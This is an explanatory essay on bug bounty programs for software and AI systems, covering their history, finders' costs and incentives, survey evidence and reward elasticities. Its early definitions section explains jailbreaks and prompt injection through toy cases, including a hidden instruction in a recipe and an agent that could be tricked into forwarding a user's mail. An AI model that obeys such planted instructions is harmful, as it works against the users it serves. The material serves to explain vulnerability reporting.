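# Bug bounties for AI systems: how rewards, time costs and legal risk decide which flaws get reported

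## How outsiders report flaws, from software to AI

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in its products. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, offered one in 1995, and larger software companies later followed. Since 2023, several AI developers have offered bounties, first for ordinary security holes in their websites and apps and later for some kinds of model misbehavior.

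The outsider, or finder, may be a professional who looks for flaws full time or a customer who found one by chance. No company can make the finder report it. The finder can sell the discovery, post it on social media or lose interest. Whether a flaw reaches the vendor (the company that makes the product) depends partly on money, but also on how many hours a report takes and the chance that the vendor responds with a legal threat. Because of this legal risk, some vendors offer a legal safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research.

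### The basic terms

"Flaw" is the broadest term for what outsiders report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys AI reporting channels and proposes a common form, applies it to any condition or behavior that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker. For example, a model has a flaw if its developer promises gender-neutral translations and it translates every reference to a nurse as "she".

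A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a security property. If changing one digit in a web address opens a stranger's shopping list, the site has a vulnerability.

Two more terms, jailbreak and prompt injection, are specific to AI. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer has trained or filtered it to refuse. For example, a model that will not swear at people starts swearing when a user asks it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads. Someone might hide a line in a pancake recipe telling any AI system to end its summary with the word "marmalade", and a model summarizing the recipe then does so. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user wants the forbidden output.

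The marmalade trick becomes more serious when the model is part of an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools. An agent can book a table by opening a restaurant's site, filling in the form and sending the confirmation. If it can also read its user's mail, a hidden instruction on the site might get it to forward that mail to a stranger.

### From discovery to publication

Suppose the web address with the changeable digit belongs to an AI developer, and the pages it leads to are saved chats. The finder confirms the problem using two accounts of her own, so that she doesn't read anyone else's conversations, and writes down the steps she took.

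An outsider who finds a flaw needs a way to report it. Many vendors hire a platform, a company that takes in reports for them. Anthropic uses HackerOne, and OpenAI (2023) chose Bugcrowd to manage both submissions and rewards. Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail its staff need to reproduce the issue.

The next step is triage, in which staff at the platform or the vendor sort incoming reports into valid, invalid, duplicate and out of scope. The scope is the set of systems and kinds of flaw that the program covers. Under the rule on duplicates, a finder can do faultless work and get nothing because someone else filed the day before. Google set out this rule in the Chromium Blog's *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010), when it began paying for flaws in Chromium, the open-source base of its Chrome browser. Only the earliest report in the bug tracker could earn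 money, and only if the developers did not already know of the issue. A report can also land in the wrong program. OpenAI (2026) runs separate programs for security and safety, and their teams pass reports to each other.

The vendor then rates the severity of the remaining reports and usually bases the reward on that rating. Google gave this job to a panel of five named people. The base reward was $500, and a bug that the panel found particularly severe or clever earned $1,337. The finder therefore learns the exact reward only after doing the work, and from the party that pays it.

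The vendor's engineers write the fix, and a good report helps them do it faster. OpenAI told finders that a reliable proof of concept (a working demonstration of the flaw) helps its engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker can exploit it (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Reporting is harder when the flaw is in a component that several vendors share. The finder can then turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which takes vulnerability reports about any maker's systems and works with the organizations concerned. Longpre and colleagues found that AI developers do not by default pass reports on to one another, even though one jailbreak may work on many companies' models. Unless a coordinator gets involved, the finder has to write to each developer.

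A fix may also take a long time, or never come, after a flaw is reported. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software and has people review the results before it reports them. By November 2, 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the rest may have been reported recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic.

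Google needed the finder's contact details to pay a reward, and it could not pay minors or residents of countries under the strictest US export restrictions.

Under coordinated disclosure, finders report a flaw privately and publish it only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Google let Chromium finders publish once it had fixed the bug, and credited them in the release notes. Some AI programs are much stricter. Finders who join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. This makes the program less rewarding for finders who want a public record of their work.

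### Bounties, disclosure programs and hired testers

A vulnerability disclosure program, like a bug bounty, accepts reports under stated rules, but it pays nothing. Anthropic had one on HackerOne until May 2026, when it closed the program to new reports and sent finders to its bug bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026).

In a penetration test, the vendor hires specialists to attack an agreed target for an agreed time. Red teaming is a looser term. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes red teams as professionals who look for weaknesses in a system from an adversary's point of view. In-house red teamers earn a salary, and at the time most AI red teams worked inside large companies and government laboratories.

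The different ways of finding and reporting flaws overlap in practice. OpenAI hired the security firm SpecterOps for continuous red teaming of its corporate, cloud and production systems, as Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. OpenAI's own engineers also use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test the fixes. HackerOne sells bounties, disclosure programs, penetration tests and AI red teaming.

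A vendor that commissions a penetration test pays for the testers' time even if they find nothing. Under a bounty, finders go unpaid for searches that turn up nothing, for duplicates, and for reports the vendor judges too minor to reward. This makes bounties look cheap to the vendor. It also means that the supply of reports depends on how outsiders judge their own odds, which the vendor can influence but not control.

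### From Netscape to the safety programs

Netscape announced its "Bugs Bounty" on October 10, 1995, together with a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Newspapers had reported bugs in its browsers on their front pages that year, and public confidence had suffered, according to *Implementation Flaws*, a chapter in a book on web security. A spokesperson said in Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995) that, as far as the company could tell, nobody had run such a contest before.

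Netscape offered $1,000 for a severe security bug if nobody had found it earlier and Netscape could reproduce it and agreed it was severe. Programs in 2026 still set similar conditions. Less serious finds earned merchandise, including a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. In *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a pseudonymous writer on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for people interested in cryptography, criticized the offer, calculating that all the mugs together cost about as much as one Netscape share. The writer also objected that Netscape would not guarantee an answer to every question, and had contacted the company about a possible problem the day before without hearing back.

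Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) announced a $500 prize for critical bugs in the Mozilla Foundation's software, and Google adopted the same figure for Chromium in January 2010. That November, Google extended its rewards to web services such as YouTube, with a maximum of $3,133.70, according to Prince's *Google Expands Vulnerability Program to Web Applications* (2010). Facebook started offering bounties in July 2011 and typically paid $500 to the first person to report a bug that could compromise user data, according to AFP's *Facebook offers rewards to security bug hunters* (2011). By 2021 the company, renamed Meta, had received more than 150,000 reports and rewarded a little over 7,800, or about one in twenty (Meta, 2021).

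HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both startups of the early 2010s, ran bug bounty programs as a service, so a company could offer a bounty without building the whole system itself.

In 2021 Twitter offered bounties to people who could identify bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and Avin and colleagues proposed paying outsiders to find bias and safety problems in AI systems more widely. OpenAI's program, which opened on April 11, 2023, was narrower. It offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws and asked finders to report model safety issues through a separate form. OpenAI explained that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). By late March 2026 the security program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or about a dozen a month.

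An engineer can fix some security holes in an afternoon, but a model that swears when it plays a pirate may need retraining, and may still swear in other roles afterward. By 2026 developers had nevertheless set up separate programs for some of these behavior problems. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened that March, takes reports of abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a whole set of forbidden questions, and directs technical vulnerabilities to another channel. In July OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology into an ongoing private program.

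### Why vendors want reports from strangers

Google's experience suggests one reason why even a company with good engineers might pay outsiders to find bugs. Mein (2012), in *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research*, reported that about half of the rewarded bugs in Google's web program were in software from some 50 companies that Google had bought. Google's own staff presumably knew much of that code less well. The rewards were also modest, totaling a little over $410,000 for 730 bugs, or around $560 each.

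The case for outside reporting is, if anything, stronger for AI systems. People use a general-purpose model for cooking, contract law and chemistry homework, and no developer's staff can anticipate every use. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot identify every critical flaw, especially when people use a system in settings the developers never considered. They add that outsiders bring subject knowledge and independence that the developer lacks.

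Mozilla also wanted to learn of vulnerabilities before malicious hackers exploited them. Bounties gave vendors and security researchers a way out of what Avin and colleagues describe as an antagonistic relationship. Researchers could earn money from their findings, and companies got time to fix the flaws before the public learned of them.

The number of flaws a bounty misses is much harder to estimate, because programs publish counts of the reports they receive and nobody has counted the flaws that go unreported. Some evidence suggests that bounties do miss flaws. Many of the AI flaw researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about existing reporting options, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many jailbreaks end up on social media.

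Google's web program received 43 reports in its first week, though most of the staff who guessed at the number of valid reports had expected around ten. The vast majority of the early reporters had never filed a bug with Google before. Perhaps some of them already knew of flaws but saw no reason to report them, or perhaps the money led them to look for the first time; Mein's figures don't show which. Some Chromium finders said they got involved because of the reward, according to the Chromium Blog's *Celebrating Six Months of Chromium Security Rewards* (2010). But Zalewski, who had helped design Google's web program, wrote in *We're now paying up to $20,000 for web vulns in our services* (2012) that he was surprised by how many skilled researchers came for relatively modest sums, and he attributed this to an honest process and quick answers.

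## The finder's decision: when looking and reporting are worth it

The skilled researchers who surprised Zalewski by coming for modest sums were presumably weighing more than the posted reward. A simple expected-value model makes the other considerations easier to see. Expected value here means the average result a finder would get from repeating the same project many times, and a project is one attempt to find and report a flaw. Its value is

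V = q × s × (1 − d) × R + B − w × h − L

where

- q is the chance of finding a valid flaw
- s is the chance that the program accepts the flaw as in scope
- d is the chance that the report turns out to be a duplicate
- R is the reward
- B is the value of anything else the finder gains, such as reputation or new skills
- w is the value of an hour of the finder's time
- h is the number of hours the project takes
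- L is the expected loss from legal trouble or a banned account.

If V is above zero, the project is worth starting.

### One project in numbers

Suppose a finder values her time at $50 an hour and expects a project to take 20 hours. She puts her chance of finding a valid flaw at 30%, the chance that the program accepts it as in scope at 60%, and the chance that nobody else has already reported it at 70%. These numbers are illustrative, and B is zero for now. Multiplying 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 gives 0.126, so about one project in eight ends in a payment.

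A $5,000 reward returns $630 on average, which is less than the $1,000 the finder's time is worth. A $10,000 reward returns $1,260 on average, which puts her $260 ahead. A 1% chance of a $50,000 legal bill would cost her $500 on average, turning that gain into a $240 loss.

| Project | Average reward | Time and legal cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 reward | $630 | $1,000 | −$370 |
| $10,000 reward | $1,260 | $1,000 | +$260 |
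| $10,000 reward, with the legal risk | $1,260 | $1,500 | −$240 |
| $5,000 reward, s up from 0.6 to 0.9 | $945 | $1,000 | −$55 |
| $5,000 reward, d down from 0.3 to 0.1 | $810 | $1,000 | −$190 |
| $5,000 reward, both changes | $1,215 | $1,000 | +$215 |

Raising s by half helps the finder as much as raising R by half, because the two are multiplied. Together, better odds that a report is in scope and that it isn't a duplicate make the $5,000 program almost as attractive as one that pays $10,000.

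A vendor can raise s by accepting more kinds of flaw, but it will pay more in rewards. It can also write clearer rules, so that finders drop out-of-scope ideas before spending time on them. If the finder in the example knew in advance that her target was in scope, s would be 1 and the $5,000 project would gain her $50 on average, without the program widening its scope.

By contrast, the finder bears L on every project, including the seven in eight that earn nothing, so the vendor would have to add almost $4,000 to the reward to make up for $500 of expected legal cost. A vendor that never meant to sue could get at least part of the same effect by promising not to. The risk of losing an account also adds to L, particularly for someone who relies on an AI service for work. A 5% chance of losing an account worth $2,000 to her adds another $100.

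Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that Google received more high-value bugs after it raised its rewards. But a higher reward R also draws in finders who compete with one another, which can raise d, the chance of a duplicate. In the example, the gain from doubling R disappears once d rises from 30% to about 44%.

### After the discovery

Once a finder has found a flaw, she only has to decide whether to report it. She can't get back the hours she spent searching, so they shouldn't affect that decision.

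Suppose the search took 16 of the 20 hours and the write-up will take the other four. A report now has a 42% chance of earning $5,000 (0.6 × 0.7), so its expected value is $2,100, and writing it takes $200 of time. Reporting is worthwhile, even though the project as a whole had an expected loss. At this level, a modest change in the reward would affect how many people look for flaws, but hardly anyone who had already found one would withhold it because of the change.

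If the program pays only $500, Google's original base reward for Chromium bugs, the report is worth $210, just $10 more than the same $200 of time. Even a slight worry about legal action is then enough to make not reporting the better choice.

That worry grows at the reporting stage, because a report identifies the tester. Someone who probes a website and says nothing may never attract attention, but reporting a flaw means giving the company her name, usually her payment details, and a written account of what she did. If a chatbot requires a login, the developer may already be able to link the tests to an account, but it still learns from the report what she was trying to do.

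How much this matters depends on when the risk arises. If the $50,000 legal bill could only follow a report, its average cost per project would be $150 rather than $500, since seven in ten searches find nothing to report. The $10,000 project would again be worth starting. But a finder could then avoid the whole risk by not reporting the flaw.

Instead of reporting the flaw or staying silent, the finder can publish it. Publishing may bring her attention and lets users protect themselves, but it also informs attackers and may disqualify her from the reward. Posting a jailbreak on social media takes a minute and needs nobody's approval.

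A finder can also sell a flaw instead of reporting it. According to *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), a blog post from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, the right buyer may pay up to millions of dollars for an exploitable flaw that the vendor doesn't know about. Few bounties come close to that, so a finder who cared only about money would often sell. But the post's author saw no evidence that researchers shop around like this, and thought the choice was mostly a moral one.

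Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, asked active bounty hunters about selling bugs on black markets, where the buyers are criminals, and gray markets, where government agencies buy legally. One of the three hunters who concentrated on particular products said they could sell for a high price, while none of the four who moved between many programs said so. Seven answers are too few to show how common selling is, and people may not admit to it in a survey. Still, it makes sense that the specialists would be more tempted, since they typically spent days on a bug and would mind a low reward more.

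A finder can also use the flaw. Exploiting a security hole is often a crime, but a person who has found a jailbreak may just want to keep using it. If they report it, the developer may block it, and the model leaves out this drawback of reporting.

In HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report*, half of the hackers surveyed had found a bug and not disclosed it. Of those, 27% said there was no channel for reporting it, another 27% said the company had been unresponsive or difficult in the past, and only 19% cited the lack of a bounty. HackerOne sells reporting channels, so it had a commercial reason to highlight these answers, but they fit the arithmetic above, which shows that once someone has found a flaw, the trouble of reporting it can matter more than the reward.

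### What hunters say they weigh

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on finders' motives. In 2019, the researchers asked 56 bug hunters, meaning finders who go looking for bounties, to list whatever affected their choices, and condensed the answers into 54 factors. A second group of 159 hunters then rated each factor on a seven-point scale. Finally, the researchers interviewed 24 hunters for an average of 43 minutes each.

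Most of the 159 respondents probably came through direct messages to 586 people who had a public bug report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd in the first half of 2020. They were young and overwhelmingly male, and 64 of them lived in South Asia. Bounties had also worked for them at least once. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part but couldn't. The answers concern ordinary software, because most AI bounties did not yet exist.

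The researchers scored the factors using only whether a hunter rated one above another, instead of averaging the ratings. The chance that a hunter prefers one factor to another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of the two scores. This table lists the top five factors in three of the study's four groups, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Choosing a program | Benefits of bounties | Challenges |
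|---|---|---|
| Scope, 0.156 | Money, 0.191 | Poor responsiveness, 0.130 |
| Reward, 0.120 | Learning, 0.170 | Dissatisfaction with responses, 0.120 |
| Reward table, 0.117 | Enjoyment, 0.140 | Unclear scope, 0.082 |
| Familiar technology, 0.113 | Legal safe harbor, 0.118 | Poor platform support, 0.079 |
| Legal safe harbor, 0.098 | Flexible work, 0.095 | Duplicates, 0.078 |

Money ranked first among the benefits, as expected from the model, but only slightly ahead of learning. By the formula, a hunter picks money over learning about 53% of the time.

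When choosing a program, hunters preferred scope to reward as a reason about 57% of the time. Fifteen interviewees liked broad scopes because they expected more systems to contain more bugs. A broad scope therefore raises q as well as s. Familiar technology also helps hunters find bugs, and one interviewee preferred a program with smaller rewards because they knew it well and could submit more.

Hunters also discounted the advertised maximum reward. Three interviewees looked mainly at what a program paid for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they doubted they would find anything critical. Others suspected that programs downgraded bugs to save money. R in the model should therefore be the reward a hunter can realistically expect, which may be far below the maximum.

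Among the benefits in B, reputation mattered less than earlier researchers had supposed. It scored 0.048, above only merchandise and other non-cash rewards. Learning and enjoyment make up much more of B, at least for these hunters. HackerOne's surveys put learning ahead of money, by 85% to 76% in 2021 and by 79% to 71% in its *2022 Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2022). These figures show how many people have a motive but don't measure how strong it is, so they may include people who care a little about learning and much more about money.

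The answers about legal risk seem inconsistent. Only four of the 56 people in the first survey mentioned safe harbor as a benefit, but the 159 raters ranked it fourth among the benefits and fifth among the reasons for choosing a program. The same raters ranked fear of legal threats second from last among the challenges, with a score of 0.028.

The interviews help to explain this. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees thought programs without safe harbor were risky, and six wouldn't consider one. Four were less strict and avoided only companies that had sued hunters before. If hunters mostly stay with programs that promise not to sue, few of them will feel threatened, and they may notice the promise only when it is missing. Five interviewees did not find safe harbor essential, for reasons including a belief that legal threats are rare. This evidence doesn't show how large L is for people outside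 the established programs, and the sample would not have included anyone scared off entirely by legal risk.

Akgul and colleagues also found a link between bad experiences and the decision to report. Two interviewees said they might hold back potential bugs to avoid arguments about scope. Another found exploiting bugs more tempting after frustrating dealings with a program. These are only three people, but their accounts suggest that poor communication could keep a vendor from hearing about flaws even after it has spent money to attract the hunters who find them.

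### The duplicate rule

Vendors have good reasons to pay only for the first report of a flaw. A second report usually adds little to what their engineers know, and if vendors paid for duplicates, friends could share one bug and each collect the reward.

Under the rule, finders race against people they cannot see. The vendor knows which flaws are already in its queue, but a finder learns this only after writing her report. Six of the interviewees in Akgul's study blamed duplicates on programs that were slow to fix known bugs. A bug left open for six months can waste the time of everyone who finds it during those months, and the vendor pays none of them for that time.

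The finder also has to take the vendor's word that a report is a duplicate. Some hunters suspected companies of lying about this. Four said it helped when the program added them to the original report, even without a reward, because they could then see that the original existed.

Hunters try to lower d through their choice of program. Twelve interviewees preferred newer programs, partly because fewer people had already searched them, though six preferred older ones for reasons such as the programs' experience in handling reports. Nine said that private programs, which hunters can join only by invitation, had fewer competitors; three thought they had just as many. Published reports raise d in one respect, because hunters learn new techniques from them and then race to try the same attack on other programs.

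Three interviewees considered duplicates mainly a problem with easy bugs, which suggests a weakness in treating q and d as independent. An easy flaw might have a q of 0.6 but a d of 0.8, because many others find it too, while a hard one might have a q of 0.2 and a d of 0.05. With s at 0.6, the hard flaw pays off in about 11% of projects and the easy one in about 7%. The hard flaw probably takes more hours, so it won't suit everyone, but a beginner who looks only for easy ones may do badly even if she finds many.

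It can also be hard to tell which reports about AI models are duplicates. Two people may submit jailbreaks that are worded quite differently but exploit the same weakness, and whether the later one earns anything depends on how the developer defines a duplicate.

### Who earns the money

A finder may also work for weeks without earning a reward. At the odds in the example, there is a 26% chance that ten projects in a row will earn nothing, which amounts to 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The $10,000 program still offers a gain on average, but someone with rent due may not be able to wait for it.

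*Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, draws on interviews with hackers about their working lives and describes bounty hunting as piecework, done without the job security of a company's own security staff. *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a later report on open-source software by Ellis and Bollampalli, adds that hunters have little recourse when they disagree with a program's decision. Katie Moussouris, who helped set up bounty programs for large companies and governments, told Ellis and Bollampalli that bounty hunting was "the worst gig economy job". Unlike a driver, who is paid for each ride, a hunter can do the work and earn nothing.

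Some of the hunters in Akgul's study dealt with the uncertainty by keeping a full-time job, and five said the uncertainty kept them from hunting full time. One thought they could earn over $150,000 but did not want irregular payments.

Several sources show how unevenly hunters earn:

- Hata and colleagues matched the public credits of 82 programs and found 2,504 contributors. About 60% had earned a single bounty, and the top 20% had earned 64% of all bounties. People who searched and found nothing don't appear in these figures at all.
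- Trail of Bits went through data from a book chapter, *Fixing a Hole*, on Facebook's program and 61 programs on HackerOne. The 7% of participants with ten or more bugs accounted for 1,622 of 4,145 bounties, or 39%.
- Of the 115 people who reported their incomes in Akgul's rating survey, 33 earned less than $1,000 a year from bounties and 12 earned $75,000 or more.
- Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* covered a HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 hackers, in which about 12% made $20,000 a year and about 3% made $100,000 or more.

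Even the most productive hunters in the Trail of Bits data did not earn much. The top seven in Facebook's program averaged $34,255 a year, and the top six on HackerOne averaged $16,544. Facebook accounts could not be matched to HackerOne accounts, so some people may have earned money from both. Trail of Bits, which sells consulting services, used these numbers to argue that companies should hire consultants.

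Six hackers passed $1 million in lifetime bounty earnings in 2019, according to HackerOne's *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020). Marten Mickos, HackerOne's chief executive at the time, said that only about 5,000 of its more than half a million registered hackers were really doing well, and that this was intentional (Dark Reading, *Bug Bounties Continue to Rise, but Market Has Its Own 1% Problem*). Many registered accounts are inactive, so the share of active hackers who do well must be higher than 1%.

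It is less clear how many people live off bounties. Bugcrowd reports that over 60% of its hackers see hunting as a full-time occupation, while 82% of those in HackerOne's 2021 survey called themselves part-time. Both platforms recruit hunters. In Akgul's independent rating survey, more than half of the hunters put in less than ten hours a week, which fits poorly with Bugcrowd's figure in particular.

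The model accounts for some of this inequality. An expert might have twice the beginner's chance of finding a flaw and need half the time. On the $5,000 project, the finder in the example loses $370 on average, while this expert would gain $760. Because the same offer can be worthwhile for an expert but not for a beginner, a small group can end up with much of the money without any favoritism by the vendor.

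The value of a finder's time, w, also varies. Someone who would otherwise earn $10 an hour gains $430 from the same project, which may be one reason India and Nepal are among the top three countries on Bugcrowd. Other bounties also affect w. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the open-source tool curl, told Ellis and Bollampalli that a contributor had decided to stop looking at curl and hunt for bugs in projects that paid. Stenberg then adopted a bounty himself. As far as one can tell, the contributor was still interested in curl but could now be paid for the same hours elsewhere.

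### Finders who don't fit the model

The model suits a professional choosing between programs. It works less well for people who test software for other reasons or who weren't testing it at all.

An academic's salary already covers the hours she spends searching, and a publishable result may be worth more to her career than the reward. She might search even if there were no reward. Doubling the reward might not persuade her to join a program that forbids publication, like Anthropic's program for jailbreaks, because the ban removes most of the career benefit.

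Hobbyists may not mind the hours they spend hunting for bugs. One interviewee compared hunting to gambling and said the uncertainty was part of the fun. Another looked for programs that paid nothing, because bugs were easier to find there. In HackerOne's 2021 survey, 47% of hackers took part in unpaid disclosure programs. Of these, 79% did so to learn, 57% to build a reputation on the platform and 51% out of a sense of responsibility. The skills learned in one unpaid project also improve the odds of success in the next. A calculation for a single project leaves out these future gains unless B includes them.

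A flat figure of 20 hours can mislead too, because it describes none of the hunters in Hata and colleagues' survey well. Those who concentrated on particular products generally needed several days to a week per bug, though one spent a few hours on each while a computer ran for days or weeks. Those who moved between programs took at most half a day.

Some users find a flaw by accident, without deciding to search or putting any effort into it. Suppose someone opens a chatbot to plan a birthday party and sees a stranger's conversation. She may never have heard of a bug bounty, and she doesn't know the scope or the reward, so she can hardly estimate s or R. Whether she reports the flaw probably depends on how easily she can find the right form and whether she thinks anyone will care. A higher reward can't influence her unless she learns that it exists.

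## What higher rewards buy

A vendor that raises its rewards hopes for more reports, or at least more serious ones, but it may just pay more for reports it would have received anyway. Economists describe the response with an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. If a vendor doubles its rewards and valid reports rise by 20%, the elasticity is 0.2.

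Two estimates from ordinary software put the response of valid reports of all kinds to higher rewards at around 0.2 or a little lower. The response seems much stronger for flaws in a company's most important systems, although this finding comes from one program and a small number of bugs.

### Bounties compared with salaries

Early research compared the cost of bounties with the cost of staff. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined about three years of rewards for flaws in Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers. SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013) reported that Google had paid around $580,000 and Mozilla around $570,000, and that bounties could be up to 100 times as cost-effective as full-time researchers.

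Google spent about as much on bounties as Mozilla but fixed about three times as many bounty-reported vulnerabilities. Finifter and colleagues attributed this to Google's larger number of participants and broader reward structure. But Firefox also had far more critical vulnerabilities than Chrome, probably because of how its developers had built it, so comparing the two browsers can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

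Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, collected public data on 212 HackerOne programs and 99 Bugcrowd programs in the winter of 2018–19. The average HackerOne program spent $230 a day on bounties, or $83,950 a year. The expected return was 156 valid reports a year, about 13 of them critical, or roughly $540 per report. An extra software engineer in London would have cost about $65,000 in the first year, so the average program cost more than one engineer but less than two.

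This comparison is skewed in favor of bounties. Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that it leaves out platform subscriptions, program management and the time staff spend sorting reports. It also doesn't include an estimate of how many of the 156 flaws the extra engineer would have found or prevented. Some programs also cost far more than the average. PayPal's spent $3,766 a day in its first months.

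### Why the number of reports barely moves

Walshe and Simpson also compared each program's average bounty with the number of reports it had received. The bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in reports. On its own, this is weak evidence about what a raise would do, because vendors don't set their rewards at random. A vendor whose product has few easy bugs left may have to pay more to keep anyone looking. Programs with high rewards would then receive few reports, even if every raise had brought in more.

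Sridhar and Ng tried to avoid this problem with a method called instrumental variables, which relies on the part of a change that comes from an outside event. One such event was news of major data breaches, which may push companies to start bounty programs regardless of what hunters are doing. They also used past values of some variables. Their data came from HackerOne's internal records from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 observations, each covering one program in one month.

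They estimated a median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, so a program that doubled its rewards would get 10% to 20% more valid reports. Sridhar and Ng took this as good news for small companies, which can benefit from a bounty without paying much. (Ng worked at HackerOne.)

However, their data did not measure severity, so a trivial bug counted as much as a critical one. If a vendor raised its rewards and received the same number of reports, but more serious ones, the estimate would show no gain. The data also did not measure scope, and the model explained only 40% of the variation between observations.

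Hunters also tend to find fewer bugs as a program ages. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. Most discoveries came within weeks of a program's launch, and the rate then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, hunters find about 40% as many bugs in week 10 as in week 1, and about 21% as many after a year. The rate hardly changed in some programs, such as Twitter's.

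OpenAI's security program had a similar early rush. Hunters found 14 flaws within 24 hours of its launch, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023). That is slightly more than the program later rewarded in an average month.

Maillart and colleagues explain the decline with a model. Each time hunters find a bug, the chance of finding another is multiplied by β, a number below 1, and the reward for the next one is multiplied by Λ. The expected payoff is the chance times the reward, so it falls whenever β × Λ is less than 1. For example, if each discovery cuts the chance of another by 20%, the reward has to rise by 25% to keep the expected payoff the same.

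On HackerOne, later bugs earned more on average, but not enough to make up for the falling odds of finding them. Hunters therefore did better by moving to newly launched programs. Each hunter seemed able to find only a limited number of bugs in any one program, presumably because everyone has particular skills and habits. A vendor could keep finding bugs by recruiting new hunters, and programs with more hunters found disproportionately more bugs.

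If hunters move around like this, a vendor that starts a program or raises its rewards may draw some of its hunters from other vendors. Maillart and colleagues found that new programs drew hunters away from old ones, but Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect. Sridhar and Ng objected that the earlier analysis might have cause and effect backwards, since companies may launch programs when they see existing ones receiving many reports. They had more data and a better method for dealing with that problem, but their result doesn't rule out a modest effect.

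### Google's 2024 increase

Google's July 2024 reward increase is better evidence about serious flaws. Rewards in its main web program had barely changed since 2013. Google sorts the systems in that program into tiers, with Tier 0 for those where a flaw would have a global impact. It raised the maximum reward for Tier 0 from $31,337 to $101,010 and left Tier 3 unchanged.

Wang and colleagues, most of whom were at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. They counted distinct vulnerabilities rather than reports and left out bugs from special grants and events. In the table, "high merit" means reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good.

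| Type of bug | Bugs per month | Average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 to 48.3 | $1,507 to $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | $2,292 to $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 to 4.7 | $5,064 to $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The first elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, despite quite different data and methods. It is less clear that the higher rewards caused the rise in the total. When Wang and colleagues estimated the jump at July 2024 itself, they found about 10 extra bugs a month, with an interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. The rise in the total also disappeared when they excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separate program that October.

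Tier 0 bugs increased by three a month, and here the estimated jump in July was statistically significant. The elasticity was 7.24, with an interval from 2.2 to 32.4. The interval is so wide because Tier 0 bugs were rare. The published proportions imply about six in the 18 months before the reward increase and about 20 in the six months after. I would not expect another vendor to get a response that large, but hunters very probably did turn toward Tier 0.

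Two other Google programs, whose posted rewards stayed the same, saw no significant change in any type of bug, so a general surge in bug hunting is a less likely explanation. But the average payment in those programs rose by 76%, apparently because the mix of bugs changed. The same may have happened in the main program, so the elasticities may reflect changes in the mix of bugs as well as in the rewards Google offered.

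Higher rewards affected the severity of the attacks hunters reported much less than the tier of the systems they targeted. The elasticity for high and critical severity was only 0.24. Tier 2's share of all bugs fell by about half. Hunters seem to have moved from moderately important systems to more important ones, but the attacks they found there were not always more severe.

The number of people reporting to the program for the first time each month stayed about the same. Veterans found more of the Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, and a small group of newcomers were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers, who come across a bug while using Google's products and need only enough reward to make writing a report worthwhile. Raising the reward further has little effect on them, while professionals respond more to higher pay. The data don't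 show whether the productive newcomers had left other companies' programs, in which case those companies lost some of what Google gained.

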